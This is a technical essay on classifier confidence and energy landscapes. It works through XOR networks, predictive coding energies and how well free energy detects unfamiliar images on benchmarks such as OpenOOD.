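The probability of "different" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At (1, −1) and (−1, 1) the inputs cancel, so z = 5. At (1, 1) and (−1, −1) they add up to 2 or −2, so z = −5. The network labels all four points correctly, each with a confidence of 0.993.

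At (0, 0), where there are no data, z is also 5, so the network answers "different" with a confidence of 0.993, as it does at (3, −3). At (3, 3), z is −25, and the network answers "same" with a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻¹¹.

Both hidden units output zero whenever x₁ + x₂ = 0, so the last layer receives identical features for (1, −1), (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (3, −3). This explains the first two results. Jurafsky and Martin work through a similar network, for inputs of 0 and 1, in which the hidden layer also merges the two "different" points, and explain that this makes the classes easy to separate with a straight line. Here, the merging also removes all information about x₁ − x₂, the feature this network ignores.

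Confidence exceeds 0.9 when |z| exceeds log 9, or about 2.20. This holds everywhere except in two diagonal strips along the decision boundaries, where |x₁ + x₂| lies between 0.56 and 1.44. *Bidirectional Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz, 2025) maps trained networks on the square from −3 to 3. Each strip covers about 4.4 of that square's 36 units of area, so the network is more than 90% confident on about 76% of the square.

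The strips stay the same width however large the square is, so the confident share rises to 92% on the square from −10 to 10 and to 99% on the square from −100 to 100. The plotted range can matter even more for other networks. Rashid and colleagues plotted the confidence of a network that had learned to be uncertain about added outliers. Its confidence fell just outside the data, but a zoomed-out plot showed it rising again farther away.

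The ray through (3, −3) is one of the exceptions that Hein and colleagues allow for by saying "almost any" direction. The gap stays at 5 however far we follow the ray. On a ray slightly to one side, x₁ + x₂ eventually becomes large, and the network switches to "same". At (100, −90) it gives "same" a probability close to 1, although one input is positive and the other negative.

### A second network that fits equally well

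We can build another network from the difference of the inputs instead of their sum:

z = 5(|x₁ − x₂| − 1)

It also needs only two ReLU units, since |x₁ − x₂| = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁). *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) uses this sum to solve XOR with inputs of 0 and 1, and notes that it is one of infinitely many solutions. The gap is again 5 at the "different" points and −5 at the "same" points, so the two networks have the same training loss.

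| Input | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | different, 0.993 | different, 0.993 |
| (1, 1) | same, 0.993 | same, 0.993 |
| (0, 0) | different, 0.993 | same, 0.993 |
| (3, 0) | same, 0.99995 | different, 0.99995 |
| (3, −3) | different, 0.993 | different, almost 1 |
| (3, 3) | same, almost 1 | same, 0.993 |

The four examples don't determine the label at (0, 0), yet each network gives one label there a probability close to 1. The examples fit the rule "the inputs differ" and the rule "the inputs cancel out" equally well. A person who knows what the labels mean might apply the first rule and call (0, 0) "same", because zero equals zero, but under the second rule it belongs with (1, −1).

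The two networks give opposite labels on exactly half of the square from −3 to 3. On 29% of the square, they disagree even though both are more than 90% confident.

Averaging the two networks' probabilities, as an ensemble would, gives a sensible 0.5 at (0, 0) and (3, 0). At (3, 3), though, both networks predict "same", with an average confidence of 0.997. Disagreement between networks shows that the data leave a label open, but here the ensemble gives no warning that (3, 3) is far from the data, because both networks happen to agree there.

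### What training finds

Training does produce these two networks. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights. The 296 networks that reached a loss below 10⁻¹² fell into six types. The two most common types, with 88 and 83 networks, match the first and second hand-built networks up to a change of scale.

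In the other four types, both hidden units respond in the same direction. One of them, rescaled to match the examples above and with s = x₁ + x₂, is

z = 5(max(0, s + 2) − 2 max(0, s) − 1)

This network also fits the four points with gaps of 5 and −5. At (3, 3) the gap is −25, as in the first network, but at (−3, −3) it is only −5, because both hidden units are off. Confidence therefore grows on one side of the data and stays level on the other, although nothing in the data distinguishes the two sides.

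Across all six types, 156 of the successful networks label the origin "different" and 140 label it "same", depending on their random starting weights. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) reports a similar result for inputs of 0 and 1, where trained networks of this size matched the four corners but followed two different surfaces in between.

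The hand-built networks are less confident than the trained ones. A loss of 10⁻¹² requires a gap of about 28 if the gap is the same at all four points. Replacing the 5 in the first network with 28 would raise the share of the square with confidence above 0.9 from 76% to 96%. Theiss and colleagues also prove that the loss of each type approaches zero as the weights are scaled up.

A wider network can behave better at the origin. Brutzkus and Globerson analysed ReLU networks without biases and with more than 32 hidden units. They proved that gradient descent is very likely to fit all four points, and that the hidden units end up pointing roughly towards the four data points. If we simplify this to one unit for each data point and keep the gap at 5, the result is

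z = 2.5(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

which is the average of the two hand-built gaps. It is zero at the origin, so the confidence there is 0.5. However, this doesn't mean that the network has learned to recognise the origin as unfamiliar. Without biases, every hidden unit outputs zero when the input is zero, so even an untrained network would give 0.5. At (3, 3) the gap is −15 and the confidence is 0.9999997. The simplified network is still more than 90% confident on 73% of the square.

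### Two energy landscapes for one classifier

To draw an energy landscape for the first network, we need both of its logits, not just the gap between them. We could use z/2 for "different" and −z/2 for "same", or z and 0 respectively. Both choices give the same probabilities everywhere, because the second just adds z/2 to both logits. The table gives the free energy for each choice. Its last column gives the energy of a simple density model, which the next part explains.

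| Input | Probability of "different" | Free energy, logits (z/2, −z/2) | Free energy, logits (z, 0) | Energy, four Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.993 | −2.51 | −5.01 | 0.01 |
| (1, 1) | 0.007 | −2.51 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0) | 0.993 | −2.51 | −5.01 | 23.6 |
| (3, −3) | 0.993 | −2.51 | −5.01 | 100.0 |
| (3, 3) | 10⁻¹¹ | −12.5 | almost 0 | 100.0 |

With the logits (z/2, −z/2), the energy landscape has a trench along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, with a floor at −2.51. The energy rises to ridges at −0.69 along the two decision boundaries, then falls without limit beyond them. The two "same" points lie on these outer slopes, level with the trench floor. The point (3, 3) is about 10 units lower than any of the data.

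With the logits (z, 0), the trench is deeper, at −5.01, but there are no ridges. The energy rises from the trench to a plateau just below zero, where the "same" points lie. Anyone who read the picture as a map of familiarity would therefore conclude that half of the training data are unusual.

Suppose a detector accepts an input as familiar if its energy is no higher than the highest energy among the four data points. With (z/2, −z/2), it accepts inputs where x₁ + x₂ is at least 2 or at most −2, and also the line at the bottom of the trench. Together these cover 44% of the square. With (z, 0), it accepts everything between those limits, which is the other 56%. The two regions overlap only on the three diagonal lines that pass through the data. The detector accepts every other point in the square with one pair and rejects it with the other, although the classifier is the same.

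Theiss and colleagues' networks have a single output, so the usual reading gives the (z, 0) landscape. If the networks had two outputs and were trained with plain gradient descent, the landscape would usually be close to the (z/2, −z/2) one.

### Four narrow Gaussians

Oliviers and colleagues describe an ideal XOR landscape as having well-localised minima only at valid input-label pairs. A mixture of Gaussians comes close to this. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022) studies a version of XOR in which the inputs scatter around four centres instead of taking exact values. We can do the same by placing an equally weighted Gaussian at each of the four data points, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction. The mixture's energy is −log p(x).

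The energy is about 0.01 at all four data points and 23.6 at the origin, so the density at the origin is about 18 billion times lower. The energy is 100 at (3, 3) and (3, −3). Four discs of radius 0.49, one around each centre, contain 95% of the samples but cover only 8% of the square.

The mixture also gives the correct p(y|x) for comparison. At the origin it is 0.5 by symmetry, so both hand-built networks are far too confident. At (3, 3), "same" is almost certainly correct because (1, 1) is by far the nearest centre. The first network's high confidence is therefore justified there, as it was for the perfect classifier for two Gaussian classes at x = 10. At (3, −1), "different" is almost certainly correct, but the first network predicts "same" with a confidence of 0.993.

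The best decision boundaries for the mixture are the two axes. Neither hand-built network has these boundaries. The simplified wide network does, but its energy landscape is very different from the mixture's. With the logits (z/2, −z/2), its free energy is −7.5 at (3, 3), compared with −2.51 at the data, so even the best boundaries don't confine low energy to the data.

The standard deviation of 0.2 is an assumption, since four exact points don't show how far inputs scatter. At 0.5, the density at the origin would be only about 14 times lower than at the data. A density model replaces the arbitrary offset with an explicit but possibly wrong assumption about which inputs are plausible.

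### Limits of a two-dimensional example

The 76% figure is a share of the square's area, so it doesn't measure how often a classifier would be overconfident in use. That depends on which unfamiliar inputs the classifier receives, and real inputs aren't spread evenly over a square.

The shape of the landscape also depends heavily on the inputs having only two dimensions. Four points in a plane can require a nonlinear decision boundary, as XOR does. In three or more dimensions, a linear classifier can separate four points under any labelling unless they lie in a single plane, which four images would almost never do. The trench and the ridges therefore result from this particular arrangement in a plane, and we shouldn't expect to find them around four photographs.

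Limiting the range of inputs stops confidence from growing with distance from the data, but it doesn't determine the labels between the data points. Researchers often scale pixel values to lie between −1 and 1, as Oliviers and colleagues do. If the XOR inputs had the same limits, (3, 3) would not be a valid input, and the four data points would be the corners of the permitted square. Inside the square, the first network's confidence never exceeds 0.993, and with the logits (z/2, −z/2) its energy never falls below that of the data. But its confidence would still be above 0.9 on 56% of the square, including at the origin.

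The largest difference is probably that image networks learn their features. In the hand-built networks, we know which direction doesn't affect the hidden units, and moving from (1, 1) to (3, 3) is certain to strengthen their response. Kang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar photograph often produces a weaker response in image networks. Confidence can therefore fall where the XOR example suggests it would rise.

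A network's size can also affect which features it learns. Brutzkus and Globerson extended XOR to inputs made of many pairs of −1s and +1s, labeled positive if any pair has two equal values. Small networks could fit the training set perfectly and still misclassify new inputs, because their units detected only some of the relevant patterns. Larger networks detected more of the patterns and made fewer errors. In the original problem, the training set contains all four possible inputs, so a network that fits it cannot make such errors.

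## Discriminative, generative and joint energies in predictive coding networks

Neuroscientists developed predictive coding networks to model how parts of the brain might predict each other's activity. The network's energy measures how wrong these predictions are, and its units settle into a state that lowers this energy. The energy is therefore part of how the network computes, whereas an ordinary classifier has one only if someone defines it from the logits.

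### Energy as prediction error

Li, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Predictive Coding Model Detects Novelty on Different Levels of Representation Hierarchy*, analyse a version with a single layer, which predicts each pixel of an image from the other pixels. Suppose that images have only two pixels, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that their covariance is 0.7, so they tend to be bright or dark together. The best linear prediction of either pixel is 0.7 times the other, and the energy is half the sum of the squared errors:

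E(q) = ½(q₁ − 0.7q₂)² + ½(q₂ − 0.7q₁)²

The image (1, 1) has an energy of 0.09, and (1, −1) has an energy of 2.89. They are equally far from the average image, but if the pixels follow a bell-shaped distribution, (1, 1) is about 16 times as common.

The energy of a Hopfield network, an older model of memory, falls without limit away from the data, as it did for the classifier with linear logits. For the same data, it is proportional to −½(q₁² + 1.4q₁q₂ + q₂²), which is −1.7 at (1, 1) and −0.3 at (1, −1). This ranks the two images correctly, but the average image (0, 0) has the highest energy of all, and (10, 10) has an energy of −170. A predictive coding energy can't fall without limit because it is a sum of squared errors, which can't be negative.

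### Three energies for a layered network

Larger networks make predictions between layers. Let x₁ be the input, x_L the label and x₂ to x_{L−1} the activities of the hidden layers, and let f be the activation function. *Bidirectional predictive coding*, which Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz posted as a preprint in 2025 and published at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses three energies. The first two are

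E_disc = ½ Σ ‖x_l − V_{l−1} f(x_{l−1})‖², summed over l = 2, …, L

E_gen = ½ Σ ‖x_l − W_{l+1} f(x_{l+1})‖², summed over l = 1, …, L − 1

In the discriminative energy, the weights V predict each layer from the one below, starting from the input. In the generative energy, the weights W predict each layer from the one above, starting from the label. The joint energy of *Bidirectional predictive coding* adds the two, with constants that set their relative importance:

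E_joint = α_disc E_disc + α_gen E_gen

To train any of these networks on a labelled image, we fix x₁ to the image and x_L to the label, which is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The hidden activities then change to reduce the energy until they settle. Once they have settled, each weight changes in proportion to the prediction error at one end of its connection times the activity at the other. Biological synapses could plausibly follow this rule because it uses only local information, whereas backpropagation, the usual way to train neural networks, carries error signals back through the whole network.

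To draw an energy landscape, we hold the input and label fixed, let the hidden layers settle, and record the remaining energy. This settled energy is a score for the input and label together.

If every prediction error follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, each energy is a negative log probability plus a constant. For E_disc, the probability is p(x₂, …, x_L | x₁), so E_disc has no term for how common the input x₁ is. For E_gen, the probability is p(x₁, …, x_{L−1} | x_L), so E_gen models inputs given their labels.

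### Why the discriminative landscape is broad

If we leave the label free, we can set x₂ to its prediction from the input, then x₃ to its prediction from x₂, and so on up to the label. Every error is then zero, and so is the energy. This works for a digit, a shoe or random noise, so the energy landscape over inputs is flat.

If we fix the label at y instead, the same forward pass leaves only one error, between y and the network's output ŷ(x). Settling starts from this state and can only lower the energy, which gives

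settled E_disc(x, y) ≤ ½‖y − ŷ(x)‖²

With three classes and an output of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the energy for the first class is at most ½(0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.0075. An output of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would raise this limit to 0.25. The limit depends only on how close the output is to the label, however strange the input is, so the energy is low wherever the network confidently chooses that label.

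Settling can also make the energy low for labels that the network doesn't choose. Consider a network with one hidden unit, whose forward pass gives an output that differs from the label by e, and let v be the weight from the hidden unit to the output. If the last layer is linear, shifting the hidden activity by ve/(1 + v²) minimises the energy, and what remains is

e² / (2(1 + v²))

With e = 1 and v = 3, the energy falls from 0.5 to 0.05, because introducing a small error at the hidden unit removes most of the error at the output.

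How far the low-energy region extends depends on the output function. If a ReLU network's outputs are linear functions of its last hidden layer, they can grow far beyond 1 away from the data, which makes the error large again. A sigmoid output stays between 0 and 1, and where it approaches either value, one of the two labels has almost no energy.

The flat landscape also explains the results of an experiment with missing pixels. Oliviers and colleagues removed random pixels from images of digits and clothing, held the remaining pixels fixed, and let the missing ones settle together with the hidden layers and the label. In a discriminative network, the energy is already zero after the forward pass, so no force acts on the missing pixels and they stay at their starting value. The discriminative network's accuracy fell sharply when more than half the pixels were missing. The joint network filled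 in the missing pixels and stayed accurate with 80% missing.

### One lowest point for each label

The generative network works in the other direction, using the weights W to predict the top hidden layer from a label y, then the layer below it, and finally an image x̂(y). For that label, x̂(y) is the only input that can have zero energy, because zero error requires each layer in turn to equal its prediction. The landscape therefore has a single lowest point for each label.

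Training tends to place this point near the class average, since that is the image with the smallest mean squared distance from all the members. The match needn't be exact, because hidden activities can depart from their predictions to fit a particular image better, though doing so adds some energy. But it was very close in the MNIST test of Oliviers and colleagues. When they fixed a label and let the image settle, the typical pixel error relative to the class average was 0.020, on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1. For the discriminative network it was 0.313, and the images looked little like digits.

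An average can represent a class badly if the class's members take distinct forms. In XOR, both classes average to the origin, which isn't a data point. A generative energy centred on the class averages is therefore lowest at the origin for both labels. If that energy were shaped like a simple round bowl, all four data points would have the same energy for either label, and the network couldn't classify them.

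On MNIST, where the average images of the ten digits differ, the generative network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, compared with 98.4% for the discriminative one.

### What sharing the hidden layers changes

Adding the energies of two separately trained networks might seem to combine their strengths. But each network has its own hidden layers, which can settle into whatever state suits that network. In the joint network, a single set of hidden activities has to fit both the predictions from below and those from above. If h stands for the hidden activities, then with the same weights and constants,

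min over h of [E_disc(h) + E_gen(h)] ≥ min E_disc + min E_gen

Sharing the layers can therefore only raise the settled energy, and the increase is largest where the two kinds of prediction require different hidden activities. If a shoe produces the same features as an 8 in the bottom-up pass, the top-down pass predicts the image of an 8 from those features, which leaves a large error at the shoe's pixels. Changing the features to fit the shoe would create errors in the bottom-up predictions.

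Sharing also affects the energy at the origin in XOR. A generative network can give the origin zero energy for both labels. In a joint network, at least one label must have nonzero energy there, because zero energy also requires the forward pass to output the label, and the forward pass gives each input only one output.

The inequality identifies a source of high energy away from the data that a simple sum lacks. It doesn't prove that the lowest points of a joint landscape will lie on the data, because it compares networks with identical weights, whereas a joint network learns different weights from a separately trained pair.

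### The XOR landscapes

Oliviers and colleagues trained all three kinds of network on XOR, each with two hidden layers of 16 units. They measured the settled energy for both labels at each point on a grid of inputs from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.25, running 10,000 settling steps each time to make sure the energy had converged. The joint network had as many units as each of the other networks, but as many weights as the two combined.

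The discriminative network had broad regions of low energy, much like the hand-built classifiers in the previous section. The generative network had one minimum at the average of each class. When the researchers summed the two energies, both faults remained. The joint network had sharp minima around the four data points.

The *Bidirectional predictive coding* preprint describes the two parts of the joint energy as regularising each other. The generative part stretches to include individual data points rather than only their average, and the discriminative part shrinks to smaller regions around those points. This fits the argument about shared layers, although the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism.

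The preprint codes the inputs as −1 and 1, while the published version codes them as 0 and 1. With the second coding, both class averages are at (0.5, 0.5), so the generative network has the same problem there. The preprint also lists the labels as −1 and 1 but uses a sigmoid output, which lies between 0 and 1. A label of −1 would leave an energy of at least 0.5 everywhere, so the researchers probably recoded the labels for training.

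The evidence is pictures, with no measurement of how much of the square has low energy. With the −1 and 1 coding, all four data points lie on the grid, so the grid can't miss minima there, but it could miss a narrow one elsewhere. XOR also makes sharp minima look better than they would be in practice, because a landscape that memorises the four training points is ideal for it. A digit classifier with a narrow minimum at each training image, however, would give high energy to new handwriting.

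### Growing digits from noise

The researchers used MNIST to check whether the joint landscape also covers new digits. They first fixed each test image and its correct label, ran 50,000 settling steps, and recorded the 10th-percentile energy across the test images. Then they fixed a label, filled the input with random noise, and let the pixels and hidden layers change together to lower the energy.

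Oliviers and colleagues stopped when half the images in a batch had reached the threshold and discarded the other half, keeping 256 images per model. For the summed model, a discriminative and a generative network acted on the same pixels, and each had to reach its own threshold. They also tested a summed pair trained by backpropagation.

| Model | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Joint predictive coding network | 6.05 | 44.4 |
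| Summed predictive coding networks | 3.62 | 140.5 |
| Summed networks trained by backpropagation | 5.00 | 99.1 |

The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier gives each image a clear label and the images cover many classes. With ten digits, it can't exceed 10. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better. The researchers computed the features with a network trained on MNIST, so their FIDs aren't comparable with those that other papers report for photographs.

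The joint network produced recognisable digits, while the summed predictive coding model often produced badly formed shapes on a noisy background. Sharing the hidden layers probably explains some of this difference. The way the separate networks learn evidently matters too, because the backpropagation pair's FID was 41 points better than the predictive coding pair's, and neither pair shares hidden layers.

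The joint network was only slightly less accurate than the discriminative network on simple images. It classified 98.10% of MNIST test images correctly, compared with 98.43%, and 89.2% of Fashion-MNIST images, compared with 89.7%. Oliviers and colleagues trained separate networks to generate the digits, using leaky ReLU units, a variant of ReLU that they had found gave better samples.

The drop in accuracy was larger on CIFAR-10. The preprint gives an accuracy of 85.1% for a version of the joint predictive coding network that also learned a compressed description of each image. Two networks trained by backpropagation, which also combined classification with reconstruction, reached about 90%.

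### The weight of the generative part

On MNIST test images, a typical discriminative network has a settled energy of about 0.1 and a typical generative network about 50. If we add the two without weighting them, the generative energy makes up almost all of the total. Oliviers and colleagues found that the joint network's accuracy fell when they gave the discriminative part too little weight.

They handled the difference in scale in three ways. For XOR, they weighted the two energies equally. For the summed MNIST model, they rescaled the generative energy to make the two thresholds equal. For the joint network that generated digits, they multiplied the generative energy by 0.0001. If the two energies had the same typical sizes as in the separate networks, the generative energy would contribute about 0.005 to the total and the discriminative energy 0.1.

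The real sizes may differ, because the joint network learns its own weights. But the joint model differs from the summed model in the balance of its energies as well as in its shared hidden layers. The balance also differs between the XOR pictures, which use equal weights, and the MNIST images. Varying the balance in both models would help to separate its effect from that of the shared layers.

### Sample quality and detection

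Realistic samples are evidence that the lowest-energy parts of a landscape look like data, but a detector depends more on which inputs have higher energies. A threshold that accepts 95% of real digits must allow much higher energies than one that accepts only 10%. A joint network could therefore have realistic digits at its lowest energies and still give noise an energy low enough to pass the 95% threshold.

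Requiring very low energy also puts the generative network at a disadvantage. Its energy is lowest near the class average, so the search moves towards a blurred digit even if most real digits have a reasonable energy. Because the search stops at the threshold, some of the original noise can remain where it has little effect on the energy.

The image scores also have weaknesses. The Inception Score depends on a classifier's confidence, which can be high even for static like that of Nguyen and colleagues. FID is less vulnerable because it compares the images with real digits, but 256 images is a small sample, and small samples tend to inflate FID.

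To test detection directly, we would give the networks images from another dataset and check whether these had higher energies than MNIST digits. The label would be unknown, so we would have to either let it settle too or try all ten labels and take the lowest energy. The preprint has no such test, and none of the headings in the published supplement refer to one.

The claims about unfamiliar inputs changed between versions. One contribution listed in the preprint is a landscape that "benefits detecting out-of-distribution data points". In the published list, the landscape instead better captures the distribution of the training data. Improved robustness to out-of-distribution data appears in both conclusions, and the *Bidirectional predictive coding* conference slides list robustness to such samples as a benefit.

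The experiments with missing pixels show that the joint network can classify damaged images of familiar classes when given the locations of the missing pixels. This is a useful but narrower kind of robustness, since a network could have it and still label an image of a shoe as the digit 8.

### A generative energy tested on new digits

Li, Tang and Bogacz tested whether energy separates unfamiliar digits from familiar ones, using a generative network without labels. They trained it on 100 images of the digit 4. Then they gave it the same images along with 100 new 4s, 100 5s and 100 9s, and recorded the settled energy of each of its three layers.

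In the layer that receives the pixels, the new 4s had clearly higher energy than the ones the network had learned. The d′, which is the distance between the two averages relative to the spread of the scores, was about 2. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92 if both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The difference is useful for recognising images seen before, but a detector of unfamiliar classes that used this energy would raise false alarms on new 4s.

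In the top layer, d′ between the old and new 4s was close to 0, while the 5s still had high energy. The 9s were harder to separate from the 4s, as we would expect from their shape, but they too differed most clearly in the top layer. Li, Tang and Bogacz found broadly the same pattern when they trained on three digits and tested on a fourth, and when they trained on every digit except 1.

The results suggest that it matters which layers the energy comes from. The total energy adds up all the layers, so it mixes errors about individual handwriting with errors about the kind of digit. Pixels can dominate the sum because there are more of them. The test didn't include a discriminative or joint network, and the researchers leave larger image collections to future work.

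### Energy margins and mistakes on familiar images

In two studies, Jon-Paul Cacioli compares predictive coding energies with ordinary softmax outputs as scores for separating a network's correct answers from its mistakes on CIFAR-10. All the test images belong to the ten known classes, so the results apply to confidence in general and only indirectly to unfamiliar inputs.

The energy score requires ten runs per image. In each run, Cacioli fixed a different one of the ten labels, let the network settle and recorded the energy. The label with the lowest energy is the network's answer, and the gap to the second-lowest energy is the energy margin. The softmax margin is the gap between the two highest class probabilities from a single forward pass.

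Cacioli (2026), in *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax in Discriminative Predictive Coding*, argues that the energy margin contains little that the softmax margin doesn't. The networks in this study have a different energy from the discriminative one above, although Cacioli calls them discriminative too. Their energy combines top-down prediction errors between layers with cross-entropy at the output. For class k, it is approximately

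E_k(x) ≈ −log p_k(x) + R_k(x) + C(x)

Here p_k is the softmax probability, R_k is a residual from predictions in the lower layers, and C is the same for every class. Subtracting the lowest energy from the second lowest cancels C and leaves the difference between two log-probabilities plus the difference between two residuals. Nothing in training makes the residuals correlate with whether the answer is right, so Cacioli expected them to act mostly as noise.

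The derivation is not a full proof. Once the output is fixed at a label, the cross-entropy term no longer depends on the image. With ten classes, it equals log(1 + 9/e), or about 1.46, for every label. The class probabilities must therefore enter the derivation through the distance between the layer below and the top-down prediction for each class. Cacioli assumes that training makes this distance behave like −log p_k and acknowledges that the derivation relies heavily on this assumption.

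The measurements agreed with the prediction, though they came from a single seed and 1,280 test images. After 25 passes through the training data, the AUROC for separating correct answers from mistakes was 0.766 for the energy margin and 0.871 for the softmax margin. Settling barely changed the network, lowering its energy from 25.09 to 25.07 in 13 steps. Adding random noise during settling made the energy margin worse.

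Cacioli also trained an ordinary network by backpropagation and afterwards added a decoder that predicted each layer from the one above. In this network, the energy margin was only 0.009 behind softmax. The two margins can therefore be similar without predictive coding training.

Even if this result held exactly, the energy might still help detect unfamiliar images. The cancelled term C(x) includes any reconstruction error that is the same for all labels, and this error might well be large for an unfamiliar image. An energy margin discards this shared error, much as softmax discards a constant added to every logit. A detector could instead use the lowest energy, which retains it.

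### Cross-entropy, squared error and the joint network

Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, repeated the comparison with ten seeds and added two kinds of training, one that replaced cross-entropy at the output with squared error and one that used the joint energy of Oliviers and colleagues. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and main analyses before training any of the networks.

| Training | AUROC, energy margin | AUROC, softmax margin | Difference | Average length of logit vector |
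|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.760 | 0.842 | −0.082 | 11.5 |
| Squared error | 0.799 | 0.836 | −0.037 | 0.78 |
| Joint energy | 0.832 | 0.824 | +0.008 | 0.78 |

The joint network's small lead appeared with all ten seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the generative part supplied less than 1% of the energy, and changing its weight between 0.001 and 0.000001 left the energy margins the same. The joint network's hidden layers moved only about 1.6 times as far during settling as the cross-entropy network's, and Cacioli had planned to credit the joint network's dynamics only if they moved at least ten times as far. The lead therefore isn't evidence that a generative landscape helps find mistakes.

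The form of the squared error helps to explain why the two margins are so close in this network. Before settling, and up to a constant factor, the discriminative energy for label k is

½‖y_k − ŷ‖² = ½ + ½‖ŷ‖² − ŷ_k

The first two terms are the same for every label, so the gap between the two lowest energies is the gap between the two highest outputs. The softmax margin is calculated from those same outputs, although settling then changes the energies somewhat.

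The lengths of the logit vectors differ because squared error is lowest when the output matches a label vector of length 1, while cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others widens. To test the effect of length, Cacioli ran an analysis that wasn't in the registered plan, dividing the logits of the cross-entropy networks by about 15 to make them about as short as those of the other networks. The AUROC of the softmax margin fell from 0.841 to 0.789, and its lead over the energy margin shrank from 0.080 to 0.027.

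With more than two classes, rescaling the logits can change how images rank by softmax margin. Suppose one image has logits of 6, 4.5 and eight zeros, and another has one logit of 2 and nine zeros. Their softmax margins are 0.63 and 0.39. If we divide all the logits by 15, the margins become 0.0131 and 0.0141, so the second image now ranks higher. After the division, the eight unlikely classes have much more influence on the first image's score.

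This also makes the joint network's lead of 0.008 harder to interpret. With ten classes, a logit vector of length 0.78 can't give a confidence above about 0.20. Multiplying the joint network's outputs by a constant before applying softmax might improve the ranking and remove the lead, but Cacioli rescaled only the cross-entropy networks. Even without that adjustment, the joint network's energy margin had an AUROC of 0.832, lower than the 0.842 for the cross-entropy network's softmax margin.

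## How well energy detects unfamiliar images

To detect unfamiliar images with free energy, we choose a threshold, accept the inputs whose energy is below it and reject the rest. Liu and colleagues proposed this for classifiers that have finished training, so the weights and predicted labels don't change. One way to set the threshold is to compute the energies of 1,000 familiar images that the network did not train on, sort them from lowest to highest and take the 950th. The detector will then accept about 95% of familiar images. This procedure uses no unfamiliar images, so it doesn't measure how many of them the detector will accept.

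If unfamiliar images are rare, even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector sees 10,000 images and rejects 67 of the 100 unfamiliar images and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Almost nine out of ten of its rejections are mistakes.

### What energy adds to confidence

In the earlier example from Liu and colleagues, the classifier was almost equally confident about the CIFAR-10 photograph and the SVHN house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, so an energy threshold of −9 separates them. A confidence threshold that separates them would have to be at least 0.99, and would probably reject many ordinary photographs too. Nearly all of the difference in energy comes from the largest logit, while confidence depends only on how that logit compares with the others.

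AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score ranks the images, so energy can do better only by ranking some of them differently, not just by spreading the scores more widely. The table shows four invented images for a ten-class network whose logits sum to zero.

| Image | Logits | Confidence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, clear photograph | 12, then nine of −1.33 | 0.99999 | −12.0 |
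| Two known classes in one photograph | 10, 10, then eight of −2.5 | 0.50 | −10.7 |
| New class, weak resemblance to one known class | 7.2, then nine of −0.8 | 0.997 | −7.2 |
| New class, strong resemblance to two known classes | 9, 9, then eight of −2.25 | 0.50 | −9.7 |

An energy threshold of −9 accepts both familiar images and rejects the third image. No confidence threshold can do this, because the photograph with two known classes has a much lower confidence than the third image. But the same energy threshold also accepts the fourth image, which a confidence threshold of 0.9 would reject. An even split between two classes halves the confidence, but it also slightly lowers the energy, and lower energy counts as more familiar.

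### The first results and later benchmarks

Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on six other datasets. Scoring images by energy instead of confidence lowered the average FPR95 from 0.510 to 0.330. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets, from 0.885 to 0.852 on textures and from 0.919 to 0.910 on SVHN.

On SVHN, the FPR95 still improved, from 0.485 to 0.356. Since AUROC covers all thresholds, energy must have accepted more house numbers than confidence did at some other thresholds, probably stricter ones. Ambiguous photographs may explain the lower FPR95. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images has to accept most of the ambiguous ones, which rank very low by confidence. Energy ranks them higher, so its threshold can be stricter.

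The gain was smaller for a network trained on CIFAR-100, where the average FPR95 fell from 0.804 to 0.736. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance did better, at 0.540, but unlike energy, it needed tuning.

Later researchers made the tests more demanding. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared nearly 40 methods under the same conditions. They excluded a resized version of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, because obvious artefacts in its images make detection trivial. Liu and colleagues had used that version, and energy did especially well on it, but leaving it out changes their average little. Energy still lowers the FPR95 from 0.508 to 0.341.

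The next table gives the AUROC for confidence and energy on the four OpenOOD benchmarks. For the two ImageNet benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by how difficult they were for detectors.

| Training set | Near-OOD, confidence | Near-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, confidence | Far-OOD, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
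| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.852 | 0.895 |

Energy does better on every far-OOD group, most clearly with 1,000 classes, but gives almost no advantage on near-OOD images. The CIFAR-10 differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. The largest logit does about as well as energy throughout, with scores of 0.765 and 0.896 on the 1,000-class benchmark. This is unsurprising because the free energy is always within log K of minus the largest logit.

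No method came first on every benchmark. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space beat energy on both CIFAR-10 groups, scoring 0.906 and 0.930. ASH, which removes many of the smaller activations before computing the score, reached 0.957 on far-OOD images in the 1,000-class benchmark.

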